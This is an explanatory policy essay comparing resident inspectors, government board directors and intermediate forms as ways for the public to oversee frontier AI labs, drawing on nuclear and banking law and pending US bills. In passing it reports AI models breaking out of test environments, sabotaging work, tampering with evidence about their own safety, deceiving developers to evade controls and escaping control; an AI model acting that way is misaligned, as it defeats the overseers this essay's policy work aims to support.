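# Resident inspectors or government board seats: two ways for the public to oversee AI labs

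## Inspectors and directors: what each one is

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. Its managers take risks that fall partly on people who neither work for the company nor own shares in it. Governments have faced this situation in nuclear power and banking, and they have two established ways of putting someone inside a company on the public's behalf. A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who is permanently based at the company she inspects. A government director is a voting board member chosen by a government. Draft bills on AI oversight are now circulating in the US Congress, so it has become a practical question whether any public representative inside a frontier lab should inspect it or help govern it.

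### What a board does

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the company's largest commitments, such as mergers, and oversees how managers handle risk. Shareholders normally elect directors and can vote them out, but the government appoints its own director and decides whether they stay. The board decides by majority vote, and a director acting alone cannot give an engineer orders. The average board in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has 10.7 members, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025). One government director on a board of that size would hold about a tenth of the votes.

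Boards don't meet often. Spencer Stuart reviewed the filings of 488 of these companies and found an average of 7.1 board meetings in the year to April 2025, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. The median was six, or one every two months. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* (2025) gives a range from two meetings to nearly thirty, with a third of boards at five or fewer. Committees do some of the work between full meetings, and in one survey that Korn Ferry cites, 40% of boards also held monthly or weekly calls. Even so, 53% of directors told the trade publication Corporate Board Member that they don't often receive real-time data between meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the index, so these figures don't cover their boards.

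Management runs the company in the meantime, and at the labs that includes making most decisions about safety. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, in-house experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They then send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose members of its board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

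OpenAI's rules are similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision on deployment, including how much remaining risk to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership can go ahead without it. A committee of the board gets "visibility" into the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers to these rules. The power to reverse a decision is considerable on paper, but its value depends on timing, because a board can withdraw a product but can't call back a model that someone has already stolen or misused.

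Managers also prepare most of what the directors read. OpenAI said when it set up its board's safety committee that company leadership briefs the committee on the tests the company has run before major releases. A director can ask for more, but she has to know what to ask for, and she starts from an account written by the people she oversees.

### What an inspector does

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and oversees nuclear plants, runs the best-known programme of resident inspectors. It began as a trial in 1974 and became a full programme in 1978, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Each resident inspects one plant full-time, and every site has an office with at least two residents, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector* entry. A local radio report, IPM Newsroom's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an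 eye on Clinton plant*, says that the office at the Clinton plant in Illinois is officially a small patch of federal land and that the inspectors can go anywhere in the plant at any time.

A resident inspector starts the morning in the control room, where the operators tell her the state of the reactor. She also attends the meeting where managers plan the day's work. Then she chooses what to inspect, which might mean reading the operators' logbook, watching a test or repair of an important system, or checking the plant's records of faults to see whether the fixes worked. She asks employees whether they have safety concerns, and they can bring allegations directly to her. She does some inspections at night or on weekends. After an accident or near miss, she gives the NRC its first evaluation of the event.

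The resident inspector reports to the NRC. If she finds a serious problem, she tells her managers and the plant's operators, who have to correct it, and the NRC then considers whether to take enforcement action. The inspection results go into public quarterly reports. The plant's owner can complain about her, but only the NRC can dismiss or reassign her. She doesn't run the plant or sign off on restarting a reactor, and the operator remains responsible for safety.

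Bank examiners do comparable work on a bank's risks and controls, and regulators assign each of the largest banks its own team. In a frontier lab, the equivalent of the control room would be the training logs, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the message channels where researchers argue about what those results mean.

### Decisions that come before release

A safety decision is a choice by a lab that changes the risk it imposes on others. One example is starting a training run, the long computation that produces a model, which also involves choosing the data and which behaviour to reward. Another is internal deployment, the lab's own use of a model, for instance to do AI research, whether or not the public ever gets it. Release to customers is a third, and the one that outsiders can observe. Pausing or refusing to pause is also a safety decision. Anthropic, for example,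 has committed to delay development if it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Many of these choices arise before a model is on sale, because it can do harm as soon as it exists. A thief can copy it, or staff can give it access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that could sabotage the work they do. Anthropic expects this possibility to apply soonest to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches OpenAI's highest capability level, regardless of plans for release.

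A lab can have much better models than the public has seen. In a 2026 essay, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week after its abilities surprised new users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally to work on famous open problems in mathematics. Leicht argues that the critical moment for a government to step in may come long before deployment, for instance when staff decide how to set up a training run.

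If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may remain in use throughout. Boards meet a median of six times a year, so an ordinary board could also go those 30 days without meeting unless someone called a special session.

### Information, leverage and independence

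An inspector and a director can be compared on three measures. One is information, meaning how early the overseer learns of something, how raw the material is and how complete it is. An inspector who reads a test log on the day of the test has early, raw information, but it may be incomplete if nobody has told her that another team is training a second model. A director is likely to hear about that model because she sees budgets, strategy and planned products in one place, but she will usually hear about it later and in summary. Neither job's definition guarantees information that is earlier, rawer and more complete than the other's.

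Leverage is the power to change a decision, whether by order, vote, penalty, delay or publicity. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has little leverage of her own but a good deal through her agency. A director has a vote, but her colleagues can outvote her. She can also try to persuade them before a plan is settled, a chance that an inspector with no part in the company's deliberations may never get. A lab could also change a plan because it expects an overseer to object, which makes leverage hard to observe from outside.

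The last measure is resistance to capture and to co-optation, which people often confuse. Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the company's interest instead of the public's, through material reward or a shared outlook. An inspector can be captured without being bribed. Suppose she has spent six years at one lab, likes the researchers, has absorbed their view of which tests matter, and has some hope of a job there at several times her salary. She leaves a weakness out of her report that she would have included in her first month.

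Co-optation means the company draws the overseer into its decisions, so that she shares responsibility for them and lends them legitimacy. For example, a government director might honestly weigh the arguments for releasing a model and vote yes, and someone might then use the model to do serious harm. The lab can tell its critics that the government's own representative approved the release, and the ministry that appointed her may be slow to investigate because any inquiry would have to examine her vote. This can happen even if she had the public's interest in mind throughout. Inspectors face a milder version of this risk, because a company can present an inspector's silence as approval.

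Inspectors and directors can both be captured by the companies they oversee. The NRC discourages its residents from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any past relationships with plant staff. It also sends them to inspect other sites, in its words "to enhance objectivity". Residents could once stay at a plant for up to seven years, but in September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten because the posts were hard to fill (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Long familiarity is normal in the boardroom too, where independent directors of S&P 500 companies have served 7.8 years on average. Those companies pay their outside directors an average of $336,352 a year, according to Spencer Stuart. An inspector's salary comes from the regulator, but whether a government director could keep such a fee would depend on the terms of her appointment.

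### The forms in between

Several arrangements fall between the resident inspector and the government director. The table orders them roughly by how close the public's representative comes to taking part in the company's decisions.

| Form | What it lets the holder see | What the holder can do | Who chooses the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | The site, its records and its staff, every day | Report to a regulator that can penalise the company | The regulator |
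| Embedded evaluator | Models, logs and safety practices, continuously | Run tests and alert the government | The government or an outside organisation |
| Outside auditor | The evidence for the claims under review | Give an opinion, sometimes in public | Often the company |
| Golden share | Often little beyond the matters it covers | Veto certain decisions or appoint a director | The government holds it |
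| Board observer | Board papers and meetings | Speak, but not vote | Whoever has the right to appoint one |
| Government director | Board papers and meetings | Vote | The government |

An embedded evaluator is a government or outside expert who works inside a lab, continuously testing models and watching safety practices. Leicht describes an informal job in which a few people read the company's internal Slack messages, sit in the cafeteria, go through logs, ask to talk to executives and contact government agencies directly. He wants private organisations to supply these people. He argues that government lacks the experts, that its departments are still fighting over who will control AI policy, and that lab staff would stop posting in a message channel if officials joined it. He also thinks it is too intrusive for the state to place its own people in a company's daily business.

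The drawback is limited authority, since Leicht's evaluators could do little beyond what the government asked of them. The rapport that gets people talking can also lead to capture. Leicht acknowledges this, but expects evaluators to become more adversarial once their place depends on a government mandate rather than the lab's goodwill. A mandate could plausibly reduce the fear of losing access, but it would do less about friendship and shared assumptions, and Leicht calls the problem open.

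An outside auditor is a private organisation that checks a company's safety claims, whoever chooses and pays it. Anthropic's rules for external review show that such a check can be partly independent but late. The company selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and they must have no financial interest in it. It is required to use them only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Since the board is told after the chief executive has decided, the reviewers' public verdict may come more than a month after the decision.

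The intermediate forms closer to the boardroom each give the government part of what a director has. A golden share is a special share that gives a government a veto or an appointment right without ordinary ownership. It could let a ministry block the sale of a lab without giving it access to recent test results. A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. She learns roughly what a director learns, and her leverage comes from persuasion and from what she is allowed to tell the government.

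### Presence and continuous supervision

Resident inspectors work on site, but residence is only one feature of a broader method called continuous supervision. Under this method, a regulator receives information from a company all the time, can demand more when something looks odd, and keeps staff who know that company well. Residence suits a nuclear plant because so much of what matters there is physical, such as pumps, valves and the behaviour of the control room crew. The American agency that oversees national banks has stationed examiners permanently at the largest ones, while British bank supervisors work mostly from their own offices.

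Having resident inspectors on site does not determine how much inspection takes place. In March 2026, the NRC approved changes that cut its baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38% while keeping at least two residents at every operating plant (NRC, 2026).

At a frontier lab most of the evidence is digital, and an inspector with the right access could read much of it remotely. Some tasks would still call for a visit. Tests that need full access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are safer on the company's premises, because each copy sent to a regulator is another that could be stolen. An employee with a worry may also find it easier to mention it to an inspector she sees in the corridor than to write to an agency.

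## What has been proposed for AI companies

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would have outsiders check frontier labs' models, and a fourth that would make the public half-owner of the largest AI companies. None of the four is law. The three inspection bills are the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who checks the models and whether a lab needs permission in advance.

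### Government evaluators: the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to putting a resident inspector in a lab. Its House sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy wanted "an outside set of eyes" on the labs' work.

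The bill would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic's own rules, by contrast, let the company use a riskier model internally for 30 days before outsiders see an analysis.

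How much the evaluators could find out depends largely on what they could look at besides the models they test. If they see only the models the lab gives them, they could test one thoroughly and never learn that another exists.

Leicht's worry that lab staff would stop talking openly around officials applies less to formal tests, because a model's score doesn't depend on engineers' willingness to talk. Government evaluators therefore seem better suited to testing models they already know about than to finding out about others, unless they also have a right to read internal records.

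The bill also covers decisions made before there is a finished model to test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To set such limits, CAISI would need to know how fast a lab's models were improving, which on-site evaluators could help it learn.

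Another provision would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability could give a lab a reason to act on an evaluator's warning even without a government order, because ignoring the warning might be expensive in court.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, see delay as the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. According to the paper, some people expect AI that can train its own more powerful successor as early as the summer of 2027. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have no one inside the labs during those 18 months to advise on which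 models to halt.

### Private verifiers: the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

The other two inspection bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess the labs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the Democrat Lori Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Trahan released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

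The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes how verification would work under the July text. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the verifiers. Every "very large" developer would have to retain a verifier to continuously assess its safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards. The verifier could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. This is more access than Anthropic gives its outside reviewers, who receive a finished report. The summary doesn't say whether verifiers would be permanently based at the company or have a right to question its staff.

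If a verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The verifier could not stop the model, but the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could seek a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

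These are substantial powers, but the threshold for using them is high. The July text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone develop or release certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The November revision adds a category for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own successors. A verifier who found that a lab had run its tests for dangerous capabilities carelessly would have good reason to distrust the results, but the 72-hour duty would not apply unless she also had evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

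The ordinary standard for a verifier's assessment is also open to argument. Under the July text, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to judge the benefits as well as the risk, and the company would presumably supply much of the evidence about benefits. A company that expects its model to speed up drug discovery could use that forecast to defend weaker safeguards.

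The verifier's independence is also a problem, because the developer would hire it. A licence gives the Under Secretary some control over a lax verifier, but the verifier, unlike a resident inspector, would still have a client to keep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier. With so few potential clients, losing one could seriously harm a verification business. The drafters evidently saw the problem, since the July text requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

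Only "very large" developers would need a verifier, meaning those with gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in such spending, would need only an annual compliance audit. A company that spent billions training a powerful model for its own use but sold almost nothing would fall below both revenue thresholds. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but it would have no verifier to recommend one. The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by rule but does not mention lowering them.

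All frontier developers would also have to report critical safety incidents directly to the government, including theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The government could learn about a model from these reports before the model is released, but company staff would first have to recognise the incident and decide that it met the definition. An inspector with access to the logs could make that judgement herself.

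Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on release by setting up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A release would wait until an official approved it, whereas under an emergency-order system it goes ahead unless an official acts in time. Licensing gives the lab a strong reason to answer questions promptly, because withholding evidence delays its own product. It gives the government less leverage over a company that is content to keep its best model for internal research.

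### California's auditors and the White House deadline

California's proposals resemble resident inspection more closely than the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts do. In November, the state unveiled a package that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for labs, Hashim and colleagues reported. State lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The idea combines a nuclear inspector's permanent presence with the role of an outside auditor.

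The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, incident reporting, and outside auditing and verification. That would probably have covered California's auditors. Trahan's revision sets a federal minimum instead, and none of the three inspection bills now overrides stronger state laws. A lab could therefore have state auditors on site as well as a federal evaluator or verifier. They might catch one another's mistakes, but each could also assume that another had checked a particular risk.

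The White House could have auditors in place before Congress votes on any of the bills. In September 2026, it reached an accord with six AI companies that covers the hiring of auditors and reviews by boards. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors' independence will depend heavily on their contracts, especially on whether they can take a concern to the government without the client's permission. A board review gives directors safety evidence, but it doesn't by itself give the public a vote.

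### Half the stock: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public power over AI companies through ownership. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received a stake in the AI business itself. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, the President would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm the members. The commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public and push for ones that help.

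In an op-ed, Sanders promised the public equal representation on company boards, but his office's announcement of the bill doesn't mention board seats. Board seats matter because shareholders normally elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but not on whether to start a training run or release a model. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution that needed a majority, and it would need only a little outside support to pass one. Its influence on safety would come mainly through the directors it could elect or threaten to remove.

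Owning half the shares would not guarantee the commission half the board seats, either. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the directors, so the commission's power there would depend on whether the law also changed the trust's role. Shareholders also don't automatically see test results or internal messages. Without its own directors or a special right to information, the commission could first learn about a lab's new model from the news. It would also own half of each of that lab's competitors, which creates separate legal problems.

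The fund also has a financial purpose. Sanders's office values it at $7 trillion and suggests an annual dividend of 5%, or about $350 billion, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The dividend gives the public a stake in the companies' growth. A commissioner who voted to delay a profitable model might be protecting the public from harm while cutting its payments, and the public would notice the cut first. But a commission that answers to the public has reason to care about harm to people outside the companies, which an ordinary shareholder can ignore.

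The dividend could also weaken the commission's control. If the companies paid out too little to cover it, the fund might have to sell shares. Selling 5% of its holding each year would cut the public's stake from 50% to about 30% in a decade. The fund could keep its votes only if the companies paid it large dividends or it paid people less.

### What the companies have offered

OpenAI has reportedly offered the public a stake of about 5% of its stock. If those shares carried ordinary voting rights, other shareholders could easily outvote the public. A 5% stake does not by itself bring a board seat or the veto that comes with a golden share.

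OpenAI has also published a plan for federal oversight. Its June 2026 blueprint would write recent state laws on frontier AI into federal law and then stop states from regulating separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would also strengthen CAISI, which could then supply the expertise that government evaluators need and that Leicht thinks the government lacks. But the ban on separate state rules could rule out an experiment like California's.

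Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Some industry involvement in drafting is useful because labs know things about their models that legislators need to hear. But it also lets companies try to limit an overseer's powers before anyone has the job, and rotating inspectors or banning gifts later would not restore those powers.

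### The proposals compared

The table sets the proposals side by side, together with Leicht's plan for privately employed evaluators. The FRONTIER row follows the detailed July text.

| Proposal | Who represents the public, and who chooses them | Access | Power to stop a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators from the government | Inside companies; tests before internal and external deployment | Commerce Secretary can block release or issue emergency orders; CAISI can limit the pace of development | Emergency powers almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
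| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier, retained by the developer | Unredacted records at any time | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, deployment or internal use | Licensing rules due within 180 days |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Assessment of advanced models | Release requires approval | Bill before Congress |
| California proposals | Independent auditors | Stationed inside companies | Emergency shutdowns | Unveiled November 2026 |
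| White House accord | External auditors, hired by developers | Depends largely on the contract | None from the audit alone | Hiring deadline of 31 December 2026 |
| Leicht's embedded evaluators | Staff of private organisations | Internal messages, logs, staff and executives | None of their own; they alert the government | Proposed in a 2026 essay |
| Sanders bill | Seven commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Shareholder information, and more if directors share it | Shareholder votes and pressure on directors | Introduced June 2026 |
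| OpenAI's reported offer | A public stake of about 5% | Little from the shares alone | Little from the shares alone | Reported offer |

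## What the law lets each one see, say and stop

Federal law already sets out what nuclear inspectors and bank examiners may see and do, and Congress could copy those rules for inspectors in AI labs. A government director would have the same rights and duties as any other director under state corporate law, except where Congress wrote special rules for the position. For Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, that state law is mostly Delaware's, because both are Delaware corporations.

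### Access to records and people

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a company licensed to run a reactor to open its records, premises and activities to NRC inspection, according to FindLaw's text of January 2025. The company must also provide a rent-free office where inspectors can talk to people without being seen or overheard. Once a resident inspector has shown identification and met the security and radiation rules, she gets "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to a regular employee's. Employees may not tell colleagues that she has arrived unless she asks them to.

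An AI version of the rule would need to give inspectors more access than a regular employee has. A lab may restrict its most advanced project to a small team, and an inspector with ordinary permissions could then miss the most important model. A statute could give her the same access as the people who carry out the largest training runs.

Bank examiners have more power over people. Under the statute in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, an examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. She can also examine the bank's affiliates, such as companies under the same ownership. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and can lose its right to operate. An evaluator with these powers could ask a lab's chief executive, under oath, whether the lab or any affiliate was training a model that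 the government hadn't seen.

The same statute deals with two problems that came up in the AI proposals. One is Leicht's worry that government lacks experts. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, can set pay outside the normal civil service scales and charge the banks fees to cover it. The banks don't choose the examiner or negotiate her salary, whereas a lab could do both with a private verifier. The other problem is overlap between state and federal overseers. State examiners may generally review a national bank's records only to check compliance with unclaimed-property laws. If Congress copied that provision for AI, it would shut out California's auditors.

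A director's right to records is also broad. Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets her examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, it has to prove to the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, that her purpose is improper. In a 2019 case against Papa John's, the court called directors' inspection rights "virtually unfettered", according to Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*. A director could therefore ask for budgets, strategy papers and the raw test results behind a summary.

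But section 220 doesn't let her question engineers under oath, and it doesn't clearly let her run her own tests on a model. If managers stall, she has to sue, and the lab could release the model before the court rules. She also has to be a current director. The law firm Katten reported that the court has refused to let an alleged former director use section 220(d).

The company has some recognised ways to limit a government director's access. The CLS Blue Sky Blog, run by Columbia Law School, lists a prior agreement, the use of a special committee, and "sufficient adversity" between the director and the company. The last could be a serious problem for her. If a federal agency began investigating the lab, her colleagues could argue that she now represented an opponent, and she might lose access just when the government most needed it. An inspector's access doesn't depend on staying on good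 terms with the company.

Delaware law also gives a director little reason to investigate for herself. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, she is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so she can lawfully read no further than the summary in her board papers.

A public shareholder without a director would see much less. Delaware narrowed stockholders' inspection rights in March 2025, as Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) explains. Stockholders can now get mainly formal documents, such as board minutes, the papers behind board decisions and annual accounts. For most other records, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The commission in the Sanders bill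 would have to meet that standard to see a lab's test logs, unless Congress gave it a wider right. There might also be no board papers about a model's release if managers released it without a board decision.

### Confidentiality

An inspector can tell her own agency everything she finds, but the law limits what she can tell anyone else. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a government employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An inspector convicted under it faces up to a year in prison and loses her job.

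Bank examiners face further limits on what they can disclose. Federal regulations published in the eCFR define "confidential supervisory information" to include nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains while supervising banks. This information remains the property of the Federal Reserve Board, and in most cases nobody may disclose it without written permission from the Board's general counsel, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The rule also binds the bank, so it can't freely publish or quote from reports about itself, whether favourable or harsh.

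Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed looser rules in the summer of 2026. Banks could generally share confidential supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). This would make business easier for the banks, but the public wouldn't learn much more about them.

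The NRC publishes its inspection results every quarter. A law on AI inspectors could likewise require them to publish whether a lab had kept its safety commitments, while protecting its model weights and training methods. Publicity would give the inspector some leverage even if her agency was slow to act. Under the banking statute, the Comptroller can publish an examination report if a bank hasn't satisfied his recommendations within 120 days, but he must give 90 days' notice first. That compromise is probably too slow for AI, because a lab could release a model in that time.

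Labs may also worry that someone will steal their secrets from the inspector's agency. The FDIC says bank regulators have promised to notify a bank, unless the law prevents it, within 72 hours of discovering a material breach involving its supervisory information. Such notice would be little help to a lab whose model weights had been stolen, so the weights would be better left on the lab's premises.

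A director owes the company confidentiality too, and she isn't automatically free to report to whoever put her on the board. The leading recent case involved the investor Carl Icahn's funds, which owned less than 2% of the biotechnology company Illumina and ran three candidates for its board. Shareholders elected one of them, who worked for another Icahn business. He gave the funds privileged company information, which they used to draft a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors. In January 2024, the Court of Chancery ruled that he had no right to share the information.

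Weinstein, Richter and de Wied (2024), in *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, explain that earlier cases had allowed a director to share confidential information with a shareholder in two situations. The first is when the shareholder has the right to designate her, by contract or through its voting power. The second is when she controls the shareholder or owes it a fiduciary duty, because she has only "one brain" and can't forget in one role what she learned in the other. The director nominated by Icahn's funds met neither condition, since the funds needed other shareholders to elect him and his job at a related company didn't make him their fiduciary. He had also agreed to a code of conduct that prohibited sharing confidential information.

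A government director's freedom to report to the government would therefore depend largely on how she got her seat. If a contract gave a government shareholder the right to designate her, she would have a strong case for sharing what she learned. If the government merely took the 5% of OpenAI that the company has reportedly offered and put forward a candidate, its position would be much like Icahn's. These cases all concern shareholders, so a court might also hesitate to apply them to a government that had an appointment right but no shares.

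The Icahn ruling leaves open which officials count as "the government". A director who may brief the department that appointed her might not be free to give the same papers to a safety regulator or a prosecutor. Congress could settle this by naming the office she reports to and the subjects she may report on. Without such a law, a careful director might ask the company's lawyers before calling a regulator, which would alert the company first.

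### Orders and votes

An inspector can't usually halt dangerous work herself, but her agency may be able to. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a reactor's licence, and when public safety requires it, the order can take effect before the company gets a hearing. Bank regulators can issue cease-and-desist orders, impose fines and remove a bank's officers and directors. An AI inspector's agency would have similar powers only if Congress granted them. Without them, a lab could release a dangerous model even after the inspector had accurately reported the danger.

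A director's power depends on how many others vote with her. A Delaware board can normally act if a majority of its members attend and a majority of those present vote yes. On a board of 12 with everyone present, a motion needs seven votes.

| Government directors | Other votes needed to defeat a motion | Other votes needed to pass a motion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 of 12 (one third) | 2 | 3 |
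| 6 of 12 (half) | 0 | 1 |

With half the seats, the government could block anything that came to a vote, because a tied motion fails. But if one of its six directors missed a meeting, the six non-government directors would be a majority of the 11 present and could pass a motion on their own.

This blocking power is weaker than it looks, because executives at Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide whether to release a model. If the chief executive had already approved a release, the government's directors would have to pass a motion to stop it, and with six of the twelve seats they would be one vote short. If every release needed board approval, those six could stop one by voting no. If approval required a three-quarters majority, or nine votes, four government directors would be enough to stop a release. A two-thirds requirement wouldn't let those four block it, because the other eight directors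 could reach that majority without them.

The number of seats matters less than which decisions must come to the board and what majority they need. Delaware law gives companies a lot of freedom to set these rules, and a company's charter can even give one director extra votes. On a 12-member board, a government director with 11 votes could block any motion, and with 12 she could pass one alone.

An ordinary seat gives a government director one small power to delay decisions. A board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so she could insist on a meeting. But the majority could get around her by setting up a committee to handle model releases, giving it nearly all of the board's authority over them, and leaving her off it.

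Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. A government director would be harder to remove if the company's charter gave the government a special class of shares with the right to elect her, because only the government could then remove her without cause.

The government could own a large part of OpenAI and still have no board seat or say in who governs it, unless Congress overrode the company's agreement with California. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed to the state Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which gives OpenAI's nonprofit the sole power to appoint the operating company's directors. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue most new shares that could vote in board elections.

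### Loyalty to the company or the public

Suppose a lab expects to make $2 billion from releasing a model, but there is a 1% chance that someone will use it to do $300 billion of damage to outsiders. The lab could pay at most $20 billion of that before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $3 billion, more than the lab would earn. But the lab would pay only $200 million of it on average, so its shareholders can expect to gain $1.8 billion.

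An inspector would report the danger, and her agency would weigh it under whatever standard Congress had set. A director of an ordinary Delaware company would be in a harder position because she would owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, even if the government had chosen her. She may consider other people only to the extent that doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

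She could still vote no. Courts rarely second-guess an informed director who has no conflict of interest, and she could reasonably argue that a disaster would ruin the lab's reputation or bring on harsh regulation. But she would have to argue from the shareholders' interests, and her colleagues could point to the $1.8 billion. Her case would be stronger if the release were illegal, because directors may not knowingly have a company break the law for profit. A safety statute would therefore help a government director as well as an inspector.

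Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, however, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. A director could openly oppose the release because of the harm to outsiders, or lawfully approve it after weighing that harm against the other interests.

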